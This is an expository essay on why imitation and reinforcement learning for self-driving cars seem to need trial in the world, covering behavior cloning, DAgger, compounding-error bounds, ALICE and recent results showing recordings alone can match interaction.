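# Why imitation and reinforcement learning need trial in the world, and the harm such trial can do

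## Learning to act by copying and by trial

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning train a machine to make a long series of decisions, each of which affects what it faces next. In imitation learning, the machine copies an expert, usually from recordings of a person doing the task. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and comes to favor the actions that scored well. Engineers use both to train robots, game-playing programs and driverless cars. According to *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for automated driving, they remain the main ways of training a machine to drive.

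Many imitation and reinforcement learning methods come with mathematical guarantees that the trained machine will do about as well as the expert, or about as well as possible. These guarantees often require that the machine be free to act in its environment while it is still learning. This is harmless in a video game, but a car learning in traffic makes its mistakes among people, and some of those mistakes can injure or kill.

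### One car, one minute

Suppose a car has to keep its lane for one minute and its computer makes ten decisions a second, which is a realistic rate. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a lane-keeping network for NVIDIA on video of human driving sampled at ten frames a second. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) ran their network on a real car at ten decisions a second.

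The situation at any one decision is a *state*. Strictly, a state should contain everything that affects what happens next. Kendall and colleagues used one camera image plus the car's speed and steering angle, which is less than a full state because, for example, there could be a child hidden behind a parked van. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) ignores this difference for simplicity, as the standard theory does.

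An *action* is what the car does in response, here a steering angle and a speed. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network, and it may be random, giving each action a probability. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in one run of the task, so for this car H = 600.

After each action, the car enters a new state that depends partly on chance, since the road may dip or the driver ahead may brake. The learner does not know the rules by which one state leads to another. If it did, it could calculate where its steering would take the car without having to try it.

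A *reward* is a number that scores each decision. Let it be 1 if the car is inside its lane and 0 if it is not. A policy π then has an expected total reward

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

which lies between 0 and 600, with the average E running over everything that chance can do in the minute. Kendall and colleagues used a different reward, forward speed, and ended the run when the safety driver took control, so that the total came to the distance driven without help.

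A major reason to learn by copying is that good rewards are hard to write. The lane reward above gives its maximum score to a car that hits a cyclist without leaving its lane. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that in many domains it is simple to demonstrate the right behavior but hard to design a reward that produces it.

### Ways to learn

The *expert* is the human or program whose behavior the learner copies. It need not be good at the task, and Foster and colleagues allow it to be any policy. A *demonstration* is a recording of one run by the expert. It contains 600 states and the action the expert took in each, but no rewards. The number of demonstrations is n. A hundred one-minute demonstrations give n = 100 and 60,000 pairs of state and action.

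*Behavior cloning* treats those pairs as an ordinary prediction problem. The network takes a recorded state as input and outputs an action, and training adjusts the network to bring that action closer to the expert's. Once the recordings exist, training requires nothing more from the world or the expert. The per-step error, ε, is the share of decisions on which the clone's action differs from the expert's. With ε = 0.01, they differ about six times in a minute of driving.

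When a model learns to drive by copying an expert, training measures its error in situations the expert reached, but on the road the model's own steering determines which situations it meets. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, therefore treats low error on held-out recordings as "necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability."

*Online imitation learning* lets the learner act in the environment during training. In a common version, the partly trained network steers, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in every state it reaches. If the car drifts toward the shoulder, the human expert might say "steer left, gently". That correction is added to the training data, but in the simplest form of the method the car keeps following the network. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret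 Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced DAgger, the standard algorithm of this type.

The learner here has two separate permissions. *Environment access* lets it run its own policy and see where it leads. *Expert queries* let it ask the expert what to do in a state it has reached. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two in *Of Moments and Matching* because some methods need only environment access. These methods compare the learner's own runs with the demonstrations, without querying the expert.

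*Reinforcement learning* in its usual, online form has no expert to copy. The learner acts, collects rewards, and has to explore. *Exploration* means trying actions whose outcome it does not know. An offline form learns from a fixed log of someone else's actions and the rewards they earned. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2026) sorts the field by goal and by source of data. The breakdown below adds the two permissions to that scheme.

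| Method | Measured against | Data | Environment access | Expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Expert | Demonstrations | No | No |
| Online imitation, without queries | Expert | Demonstrations and the learner's own runs | Yes | No |
| Online imitation, with queries | Expert | The learner's own runs, with the expert's answers | Yes | Yes |
| Online reinforcement learning | Best policy | The learner's own runs, with rewards | Yes | No |
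| Offline reinforcement learning | Best policy | Recorded actions and rewards | No | No |

Santana lists the danger of trial and error among the reasons people choose imitation. Online imitation gives up some of imitation's safety because a partly trained policy chooses the actions.

### The imitation gap and what a guarantee promises

Swamy and colleagues define the *imitation gap* as the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's:

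J(π*) − J(π̂),

where π* is the expert and π̂ the policy that comes out of training. Suppose the human expert stays in the lane for the whole minute and scores 600. The clone leaves the lane after 45 seconds on average and does not find its way back, so it scores 450. The gap is 150.

The learner cannot compute this number because its recordings contain no rewards. Theorists therefore prove bounds that hold for any reward within a fixed range. Ross and colleagues count costs instead of rewards, and their bounds hold for any cost between 0 and 1 per step.

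An optimality guarantee for imitation then means that, for every environment in a stated class, the gap is no larger than some bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound depends on quantities such as H and n and should shrink as n grows. The small number δ allows for unlucky data, such as a hundred recorded minutes that happen to contain no sharp bend. Guarantees for reinforcement learning are similar, but compare the learned policy with the best possible policy instead of the expert's. Some guarantees hold only in the long run. Shao notes that Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, converges to the best policy provided that it visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

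A guarantee for every environment in a class may have to cover both a dry, empty road and something like Cliff, a toy environment that Swamy and colleagues use, in which a single mistake can leave the learner stuck in a bad state for the rest of the run. A theorist can therefore refute a proposed guarantee by constructing one environment in the class where the method fails. A method without a guarantee may still drive well on a particular road.

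The stated class of policies matters just as much. Theorems commonly assume that the expert is *realizable*, meaning that the learner's class can represent the expert's behavior exactly. If the expert is a driver who checks a mirror that the network's cameras don't show, this assumption fails and those theorems no longer apply.

A clone that exactly matches a tired driver has an imitation gap of zero, but it still drives like a tired driver. The gap also measures only the final policy, not the learner's behavior during training. In the online setting of Foster and colleagues, the learner runs n episodes before producing the policy that the bound describes, and it can crash any number of times during those episodes and still end with a small gap.

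### ALVINN and the driver who never drifts

The use of behavioral cloning for driving goes back to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained a small network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. The correct answer for each picture was the curve that would bring the vehicle to the center of the road seven meters ahead. The network then steered a modified Chevrolet van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny weather, at half a meter per second.

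This first network was not yet a clone, because a program rather than a driver had supplied the answers. But Pomerleau already planned to train on a human's driving. The difficulty he saw was that the network would need examples of getting back to the center of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau had a person drive a van at about four miles an hour while a network learned to predict the steering from the camera image. After five minutes of training, the network could drive at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen. The basic version of this method had two faults. A person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network what to do at the edge. A long straight stretch also gives the network so many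 near-identical images that it loses what it had learned about curves and steers straight ahead everywhere. Both are failures of *coverage*, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the learned policy will meet.

Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples of driving near the road's edge. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of a quarter of a meter, and corrected the steering direction to match. He also kept 200 varied road scenes in the training set, which helped prevent straight stretches from dominating it. The shifted images cover the states a car reaches by drifting sideways, but not the state that follows a botched attempt to overtake.

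A quarter of a century later, Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA had the same worry, though they had about 72 hours of recorded driving instead of five minutes. They write that data from the human driver alone is not sufficient, because without examples of recovery the car will slowly drift off the road. To supply those examples, they used two extra off-center cameras and artificially shifted and rotated the images, with labels that would steer the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, their car then steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. *SAFER* also notes that demonstrations that contain no mistakes "contain no corrections either".

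### The argument

If recordings of good driving leave out recovery, the obvious remedy is to let the learner drive, make its mistakes, and learn from them. Among other road users, that remedy looks dangerous. Put together, the two thoughts make an argument against the standard online methods:

1. Without data from the states that its own policy reaches, no learner can have a guarantee of matching the expert or the best policy.
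2. The only way to get such data is to let an unfinished policy, one still in training and not yet shown to be as good as the expert, act in the real world.
3. An unfinished policy acting there causes serious harm that safeguards cannot reliably prevent.
4. Nobody may impose that harm on road users.

Therefore the standard online methods, in imitation and in reinforcement learning alike, are unacceptable for such systems.

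Premise 1 is a mathematical claim, so a proof or counterexample can settle it. Ross and colleagues give the reasoning behind it. The states a policy reaches depend on the policy itself, and because the learner does not know how the world responds, it "can only sample" those states by running the policy. The premise combines two claims, one about matching an expert and one about finding the best policy, and one could be true without the other. If both were false, developers could stop road trials and still keep the guarantee.

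Premise 2 depends on the words "real world", because some of the learning can happen in simulation. Pomerleau's first network learned only from simulated roads. Kendall and colleagues used a simulator to tune their algorithm's settings, then started again on the real car with a network of random weights. How much can be learned in simulation depends on how closely the simulated roads and people resemble real ones.

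According to Premise 3, a car that learns by trial can cause harm, and safeguards are not reliable enough once the car is among other people. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed logs, a car that explores can choose actions that end in catastrophic failure and endanger its passengers. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, add that one failed attempt can damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its plan. They define safety as keeping risks within stated limits "during learning and operation", so a system that is safe only after it has finished learning does not meet the definition. Such safeguards include those used by Kendall and colleagues, who trained on a private road, ended any run in which the car went faster than 10 kilometers an hour, and had a safety driver ready to take control.

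Premise 4 is ethical and legal, and experiments alone will not settle it. A passenger or a safety driver can agree to the risk of a trial, but a pedestrian at the crossing has usually not heard of the trial and so cannot agree. Whether someone may expose her to the risk without her consent depends on how large the risk is, what the trial is for, and who has the authority to permit it.

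## Compounding error and what each kind of access does about it

The classical case for Premise 1 goes back to a theorem in Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), which bounds the imitation gap of behavior cloning by a quantity that grows with the square of the horizon. A clone that drives twice as long may fall four times as far behind the expert, even though it makes mistakes at the same rate.

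### How small mistakes add up

The theorem depends on which states count toward ε. Here, ε is how often the clone picks a different action from the expert in states the expert reached. We write ε_t for this error rate at step t, so ε is the average of ε₁ to ε_H. We also assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state and that each reward lies between 0 and 1.

Now let the expert and the clone drive the same minute, with the same bumps and the same traffic. Until the clone makes its first mistake, it is in exactly the state the expert is in. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. From then on the proof assumes the worst, which is that the clone earns nothing for the rest of the run while the expert earns everything. That costs at most H − t + 1 steps of reward. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

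J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ Σ ε_t (H − t + 1) ≤ H Σ ε_t = H²ε.

One factor of H arises because the clone can make its first mistake at any of the H steps, and the other because it can then go wrong on all the steps that remain.

Ross and colleagues restate the theorem in this form. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) states it with ε measured on the learner's own states. That version is much less useful, because nobody knows that error rate until the clone has driven.

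Take the lane-keeping car with H = 600 and ε = 0.001, so that it departs from the expert's choice about once every 100 seconds. The bound allows it to lose 600² × 0.001 = 360 of its 600 steps. How much it really loses depends on what a mistake does. Suppose that no mistake is repairable, and that the chance of a mistake is ε at every step. The first one then comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), as *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) puts it in an informal version of the argument, and the expected loss is

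Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1) ≈ 149 steps.

Few single runs are close to this average. In about 55% of the minutes the car makes no mistake and loses nothing, and in the other 45% it loses about 330 steps on average, or more than half a minute. If the car instead gets back in its lane a second after each mistake, it loses only ten steps per mistake, and the expected loss is about 6 steps per minute. Over two minutes, the expected loss is about 12 steps if the car can recover from its mistakes and about 502 if it can't.

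With ε = 0.01, the bound H²ε comes to 3,600 lost steps, but the run has only 600, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* caps the bound at H. For this car, the bound is informative only if the clone errs on fewer than one decision in 600. The paper also gives a bound in terms of the number of demonstrations, n. For a deterministic expert and a task with |S| states, the gap is at most of order |S|H²/n, so a run twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the same bound.

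Ross and colleagues saw compounding error in Super Tux Kart, a racing game. They used a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point, and trained a simple linear controller on a person's laps. More laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and did not teach the controller how to recover from its own mistakes. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) reports that the kart fell off three or four times per lap. He rules out too simple a controller, since a linear one is good enough for this track, and overfitting, since the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error. He concludes that one cannot learn to drive "simply by watching someone else do it."

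### DAgger, round by round

When the run is short, an easy fix is to train a separate policy for each decision. The first policy makes the first decision, then the expert takes over. The expert's recorded actions become the training data for the second policy, and the process repeats to the end of the run. Each policy learns from the states it will meet, including those caused by earlier policies' mistakes. The lane-keeping car would need 600 policies, trained one after another, for one minute of driving.

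DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets much of the same benefit with one policy for all the steps:

1. The expert drives, and the computer records the states and the expert's actions. Training on these pairs produces an ordinary clone.
2. The clone drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with their own choice of action, which the car does not carry out.
3. The new pairs join all the old ones, and training on the whole pool produces the next policy.
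4. The next policy drives, the expert labels the states it reaches, and so on for N rounds.
5. The developers keep whichever policy does best in validation.

The pool matters because a network trained only on the latest round could forget the middle of the road while learning about the edge. The expert has to steer in real time with a wheel that doesn't control the car, which Spencer and colleagues count among the reasons the method is impractical for many tasks. Later versions let the human take control.

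In the original method, the expert can share control with the learner. In round i, the expert chooses each action with probability β_i, and the learner chooses it otherwise. If β_i halves every round, the expert makes every decision in round 1, half of them in round 2 and about 6% in round 5. This makes the early rounds less risky, but the guarantee requires the average of β_i over the rounds to go to zero, so the unfinished policy must eventually choose nearly all the actions.

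Labels on the learner's own states help for a reason that fits in a few lines. Let the learner drive the first t steps and the expert the rest. Compare this with a run in which the learner hands over one step sooner. The two runs differ in a single action, which the learner takes in a state that it reached by its own driving. If it chooses as the expert would, nothing changes. If it does not, the loss is at most μ, the recoverability constant, which is the most that one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over afterwards. It takes H such changes to get from a run driven entirely by the expert to one driven entirely by the learner, so

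J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ μ Σ ε_t = μHε,

where ε_t is now the error rate on the learner's states. With μ = 10, the lane-keeping car loses at most 6 steps. With μ = 600, the bound goes back up to 360.

This calculation assumes a policy that already has a small error on the states it visits, and DAgger has to find one. Ross and colleagues prove that it does if the training method has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Their proof covers strongly convex losses, which have one lowest point and curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Linear controllers can satisfy this condition, but deep networks generally do not. Bagnell acknowledges that formal results exist for only a few kinds of learner, but he finds that the approach works well with others too.

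The ε in the guarantee is also a different quantity from the clone's. It is the error of the best available policy on the pooled states, including the difficult ones that earlier policies reached. If no policy in the class can handle both the middle of the road and the edge, ε is large and the guarantee is weak. The guarantee applies to the best policy of the N rounds, which may not be the last.

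When each round contains only a few runs, the theorem requires on the order of μ²H² log(1/δ) rounds. For H = 600, the factor H² alone is 360,000, and that many one-minute runs would take 250 days of nonstop driving. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce the number of rounds to roughly the order of H. Their kart needed far fewer than either estimate. It trained for one lap per round, almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never fell after fifteen. A kart trained with SMILe, an earlier method from Ross and Bagnell that hands over control gradually, still fell about twice per lap after twenty rounds.

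The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Its clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but then learned from the expert's labels how to get out.

In both games, the failures were part of the training data and did no harm. In the kart game, DAgger's first learned policy is the ordinary behavioral clone, which falls off the track several times a lap. Each time, the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track.

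### Whether the expert could get back

Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from state s onward if the car takes action a now and the expert does all the driving after that. Then μ is the largest possible value of

Q(s, π*(s)) − Q(s, a),

over all states and actions. Swamy and colleagues describe it as roughly the number of steps that the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. It depends on the expert as well as on the road. A skid that costs a rally driver one second may cost somebody else the rest of the run.

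Two toy environments mark the extremes. In Loop, the aim is to spend time in one good state. A wrong action can take the learner to a state that never appears in the demonstrations, where a clone may keep choosing wrongly until the run ends, so its loss can be of order H²ε. The expert would go straight back to the good state, so μ = 1. If the learner can ask the expert what to do there, the loss falls to order Hε.

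In Cliff, one mistake can leave the learner stuck for good, and the expert couldn't recover from it either, so μ is about H. DAgger can let the learner go over the cliff and collect the expert's choice of action at the bottom, but no action there helps.

Swamy and colleagues make this precise with an even smaller environment, which has one good state and one bad state that the learner can never leave. The bad state offers only one action, so the learner always matches the expert there and makes all its mistakes in the good state. With the numbers for the lane-keeping car, the learner still loses about 149 steps. The only remedy is to make mistakes less often as the run gets longer. To bring the loss down to the 6 steps of the repairable case, the car could make at most one mistake in about 30,000 decisions, or one every 50 minutes.

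Driving involves both kinds of mistake. Drifting toward the shoulder resembles Loop, and pulling out in front of a truck resembles Cliff. Because μ is a maximum over all states, one junction where a mistake would be that serious makes μ large for the whole route, and DAgger's worst-case bound is then no better than cloning's. DAgger may still correct the drifting, which could be most of what goes wrong.

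One response is to have the learner give more weight to serious mistakes. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out that earlier interactive methods ignore how serious a mistake is, so a slight disagreement with the expert counts the same on an empty road as beside a drop. They propose AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) instead. Attia and Dayan (2018) summarize the procedure in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*. The learner drives up to a random step and takes an exploratory action, then the expert takes over until the end while the computer records how badly the rest of the run goes. The method finds out how bad a mistake is by making it and leaving the expert to deal with the consequences, which would be harder to defend on a public road than DAgger.

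It would be safer to predict whether recovery is possible before trying the action. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) does this in PointMaze, a simulated maze where a wrong prediction harms no one. Its method uses a learned model to predict the learner's next steps and scores how closely the predicted states resemble the expert's. The experiment compared these scores with whether the learner actually got back close to the expert's path within 15 steps. The scores predicted recovery better as the model predicted further ahead. This quantity differs somewhat from μ because the learner, not the expert, has to recover.

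*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) keeps the original definition of the constant and also uses it to limit the variance that comes from a teacher who acts partly at random.

### What each permission buys

DAgger needs both environment access and expert queries, so its success does not show how much each contributes. Swamy and colleagues separate the two by treating imitation as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent called the discriminator picks the function of states and actions that best distinguishes the learner from the expert. The average of such a function is a *moment*. If the learner matches the expert on every moment in a class that includes the true reward, the imitation gap is zero, even if the reward was never specified.

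*Reward matching* needs only environment access. It uses a function to score individual steps in the learner's runs and in the demonstrations, then compares the scores. If the average difference is at most ε per step, whichever scoring function is used, the gap over a whole run of H steps is of order Hε. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and AdRIL, which Swamy and colleagues introduce, are both reward-matching methods.

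*Offline value matching* needs neither permission. It compares the action the learner would take in each recorded state with the one the expert took. The function now has to represent the whole future value of an action, which can be as large as H, so a mismatch of ε on each of H steps can add up to order H²ε. Behavior cloning is the standard example.

*Online value matching* makes that comparison in states the learner itself reaches, and assumes that the expert finishes the run. A wrong action then loses at most μ, and the gap is of order μHε. The method requires both permissions. Its main examples are DAgger and AggreVaTe.

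| Method | Environment access | Expert queries | Worst-case gap | Algorithms | Who drives during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward matching | Yes | No | Order Hε | GAIL, AdRIL | The unfinished policy |
| Offline value matching | No | No | Order H²ε | Behavior cloning, ValueDICE | Only the expert |
| Online value matching | Yes | Yes | Order μHε | DAgger, AggreVaTe | The unfinished policy, at times sharing control with the expert |

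In this table, ε is the mismatch that the best discriminator can find, suitably scaled, rather than just the share of wrong actions. The bounds hold for every algorithm of the given type. Swamy and colleagues also construct cases showing that offline methods cannot avoid the H² in general.

Cliff shows where the difference comes from. If an offline learner steps over the edge with probability 0.6 at its first decision and makes no other mistakes, its error averaged over 600 recorded steps is only 0.001. When it acts for itself, it loses an expected 0.6 × 600 = 360 steps, the most that the H²ε bound allows. For a reward-matching learner, every step spent at the bottom counts as a further difference from the expert. An average mismatch of 0.001 therefore allows a fall at the start of only one run in a thousand, for an expected loss of 0.6 steps.

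Reward matching achieves this without asking the expert anything, but the learner has to find a policy with so small a mismatch. In a task where every action leads to a new branch, the learner must choose among whole runs. With three steering options at each of 600 steps, there are 3^600 possible runs, a number with 287 digits. Matching action values involves only 3 × 600 = 1,800 options, because the learner can consider one step at a time. Most driving tasks are far easier to search than this tree, but the learner still has to search by running unfinished policies. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) derives algorithms that learn to recover without repeatedly searching the whole space, though they still rely on interaction.

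Asking the expert can also fail. Swamy and colleagues describe a drone that learns to fly among trees from an expert who sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that aims for the average flies straight into the tree. DAgger's corrections do not help as long as the learner keeps averaging them, but a method that checks only whether the drone swerves gets it past the tree.

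### The car that keeps braking

Spencer and colleagues ask whether the learner can do without expert queries if it has a simulator and some old recordings. Their first example is a self-driving car at a yellow light. A human driver watches the light and the pedestrians. Somebody who was braking a tenth of a second ago is almost certainly still braking now, so a clone that receives its previous action as an input can predict the recordings very well from that input alone. If it brakes once by mistake on the road, that action becomes its next input, and it brakes again.

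A policy that only repeats the last action can score well on recorded data. As a rough illustration, if a driver switches between throttle and brake six times in a minute of 600 recorded decisions, the policy is right on 594 of them, but it would never switch when driving on its own. Ross and colleagues cite a related result by Kääriäinen about a predictor that trains with the correct previous output as its input and then has to use its own. For an error rate of 0.001 and 600 steps, his formula gives about 126 expected mistakes, compared with 0.6 if the predictor kept receiving the correct previous outputs.

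Researchers disagree about what has gone wrong here. De Haan and colleagues blamed *causal confusion*, in which the clone mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's decision for its cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that the data in those experiments included every relevant variable, so a learner with unlimited data, full coverage and a rich enough class of policies would get it right. They think the clone fails because its own actions change the inputs it sees, and its errors are concentrated where this feedback does the most damage. If they are right, it helps to know which states the learner reaches, and a simulator can provide that information.

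How much help the learner needs depends on the task, and Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the Easy regime the expert is realizable, meaning the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. With enough recordings its error goes to zero, so no error remains to compound. This counts against Premise 1 as a claim about every learner, and theorists have since proved sharper results for cloning with a logarithmic loss. The standard benchmarks turned out to be this easy. With 25 expert runs, plain cloning matched the expert's perfect score at balancing a pole. It scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a simulated walker and slightly outscored the expert on a simulated running robot. Its weakest result was 3,353 against 4,186 on a four-legged robot. These scores are weak evidence about traffic, and Spencer and colleagues likewise conclude that the benchmarks do not reproduce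 the compounding errors that engineers meet in real systems.

Premise 1 has its strongest support in the Hard regime. There the expert is not realizable, and the learner's errors take it to states that the expert never visits, so the recordings don't show what the expert would do in them. In general, the learner must then interact with the expert.

The regime they call Goldilocks lies between these. The learner still cannot copy the expert exactly, but the expert visits every state the learner reaches, if only rarely. Formally, the learner reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert does. The gap for behavior cloning is then at most the smaller of CμHε and H²ε. With C = 10 and μ = 10, the lane-keeping car could lose 60 steps. The recordings show how to get back from the edge of the road, but so seldom that these examples have little effect on training.

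Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts) for this regime. In its simplest form, ALICE runs the current policy in a simulator to see which states the policy reaches. It then weights each recorded decision by how often the learner reaches that state divided by how often the expert did. If states near the edge make up 1% of the recordings but 10% of the learner's simulated driving, each of the expert's decisions there counts ten times. ALICE retrains the policy with these weights and repeats the process without querying the expert again, pooling the rounds as DAgger does.

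The proof is short once the one for DAgger is in place. Averaging the weighted error over the expert's states gives the same number as averaging the plain error over the learner's states. The step-by-step handover argument then goes through as before, and the gap is at most

μH(ε + γ),

where ε is the weighted error and γ allows for mistakes in estimating the weights. If the weights are accurate and the weighted error is 0.001, the car is back to a loss of at most 6 steps. A variant compares the states that follow the learner's actions instead of the actions themselves. It does not require a finite C, but it does require that the learner can get back to the expert's usual states in a single step, which Spencer and colleagues admit is often a lot to ask.

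So in theory, a simulator and old recordings can replace expert queries. The learner still needs data from the states its own policy reaches, but if the simulator is accurate, it can get that data without driving an unfinished policy on a real road. That makes the result more of a problem for Premise 2 than for Premise 1. The analysis assumes unlimited data, and there is little practical evidence for ALICE, because cloning did so well on the standard benchmarks that there was almost no room for improvement. Spencer and colleagues only speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) also studies experts whom the learner cannot copy exactly, and uses additional recorded data to widen the range of states from which the learner starts its search.

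All of this requires the expert to have visited, at least occasionally, the states the learner will reach. Pomerleau's careful driver always kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings include nothing from the edge. C is therefore infinite, and ALICE has no recorded decisions at the edge to give more weight to.

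## When recordings alone do as well as interaction

The classical bound measures a clone's error at each decision and then multiplies it by H twice. Foster and colleagues measure the error over whole runs instead, which removes one factor of H even though the learner uses only recordings. If the expert is realizable, their result is the strongest objection to the half of Premise 1 about matching an expert.

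### Counting runs instead of decisions

Let p be the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a run. For the clone in Cliff that steps over the edge at its first decision with probability 0.6, p is 0.6, although its average error is only 0.001.

The main step of the proof is easiest to see when both policies are deterministic. Suppose the expert drives while the clone names the action it would take, and then they swap seats and replay the same minute, with the same bumps and traffic. Until they first disagree, both drives pass through the same states. So if they disagree somewhere in one drive, they also disagree in the other, at the same step. The chance p that they disagree is therefore the same whoever is driving, so we can learn something from recordings of the expert about how the clone will do on its own. The per-step error can differ between the two drives,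 because after its first mistake the clone may err at any rate.

In a run without disagreement, the clone earns what the expert earns. In any other run it loses at most R, the range of the total reward. Hence

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ R·p.

The recordings keep p small. Let Π be the class of policies the learner can choose from, including the expert. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share p of runs agrees with all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Adding this up over the class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits all the recordings has p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a million policies, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 0.0017. The lane-keeping car, with R = H = 600, then loses at most about one step.

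The full theorem also covers classes of policies that choose their actions partly at random, as most networks do during training. For these it uses the *logarithmic loss*, which is −log π(a|s) for each recorded action and so is large when the policy gave that action little probability. Summed over a run, the loss equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would make all 600 recorded choices. The probabilities of bumps and traffic also affect how likely a run is, but they multiply every candidate policy's likelihood by the same factor, so they don't change which policy scores best. Minimizing the loss therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded runs, taken whole, most likely, and it requires no model of how the world responds. A clone that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.999 at every step has about a 55% chance of matching the expert for a whole minute.

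For a deterministic, realizable expert, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

With the numbers above, this comes to about 8 steps. The older calculation takes the same 0.0017 as a bound on the error per decision and multiplies it by H², which gives 605 steps, more than the run contains. It does not use what the recordings show about whole runs, so it must cover the case where mistakes are spread so thinly that nearly every run has one.

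If the only reward is a single point for completing the trip, R = 1 and the bound is 0.014, however many decisions the trip takes. With a reward at every step, R grows with the horizon H, so the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H². DAgger's guarantee also grows in proportion to H, but only where recovering from a mistake loses little reward.

A million policies is a tiny class, though. A network with 100,000 weights of 16 bits each could in principle represent 2^1,600,000 policies, and the bound for the lane-keeping car would then be over 500,000 steps. For large classes, Foster and colleagues replace the count with a covering number, roughly the number of policies needed to approximate all the others. The theorem establishes how the guarantee changes with H, but it is not a forecast for a real driving network.

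If the expert acts partly at random, the guaranteed gap generally shrinks only like 1/√n. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), if noise corrupts the expert's actions in the recordings much more often than once per run, the natural version of cloning can need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with H.

### Why asking the expert may not help

Foster and colleagues show that online learning can't, in general, beat this bound. They construct a problem with only two candidate policies in which every learner, online or offline, has an expected gap of at least order H/n. This holds even with μ = 1, where DAgger's guarantee looks best.

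Snow gives an idea of why. Suppose that on average one run in n takes place in snow from start to finish, and that the expert follows one of two rules for snow, which look identical in dry weather. After n runs there is about a 37% chance that it has never snowed. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess costs it every step of a snowy run. Its expected gap is

0.37 × ½ × (1/n) × H ≈ 0.18 H/n.

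Being allowed to query the expert doesn't help here, because the learner cannot make it snow. The learner also doesn't need to recover from mistakes, since each wrong action affects only the step where it occurs.

### One network or six hundred

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already found that expert queries do not help in the worst case, but with a much worse error bound. It proves that no learner can guarantee an error of lower order than the |S|H²/n that behavior cloning achieves from recordings, even if the learner queries the expert during n runs of its own. In states that no run has visited, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, so it has to choose arbitrarily and can lose reward for the rest of the run.

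This was a stronger kind of result than the example Ross and Bagnell had used to illustrate the H². Their example concerns a learner that errs at a given rate, but a clone trained on just one recorded run makes no mistakes in that example.

The H² in the 2020 analysis is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result because the two cover different classes of policies. That analysis allows the expert a separate rule for every state at every time step, so the learner can't apply what it learns about a bend at second 5 to the same bend at second 50. The lane-keeping network uses the same weights at every time step. This *parameter sharing* affects the bound through log|Π|. If the car used 600 separate networks, each from its own class of a million, log|Π| would be 600 times as large. The bound would rise from 8 steps to nearly 4,000, and it would take about 4.7 million recordings to bring it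 back down. The second factor of H returns because there are H times as many networks to learn.

Without parameter sharing, interaction can substantially reduce a learner's error. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) assume that the expert can recover from mistakes. They show that an interactive learner can then achieve error of order μ|S|H/n, while no offline learner can do better than order |S|H²/n. For H = 600 and μ = 10, those rates differ by a factor of 60. They also show that when the expert follows a linear rule, the error from cloning it is of order H² if the rule changes from step to step, but only of order H if the same rule applies throughout.

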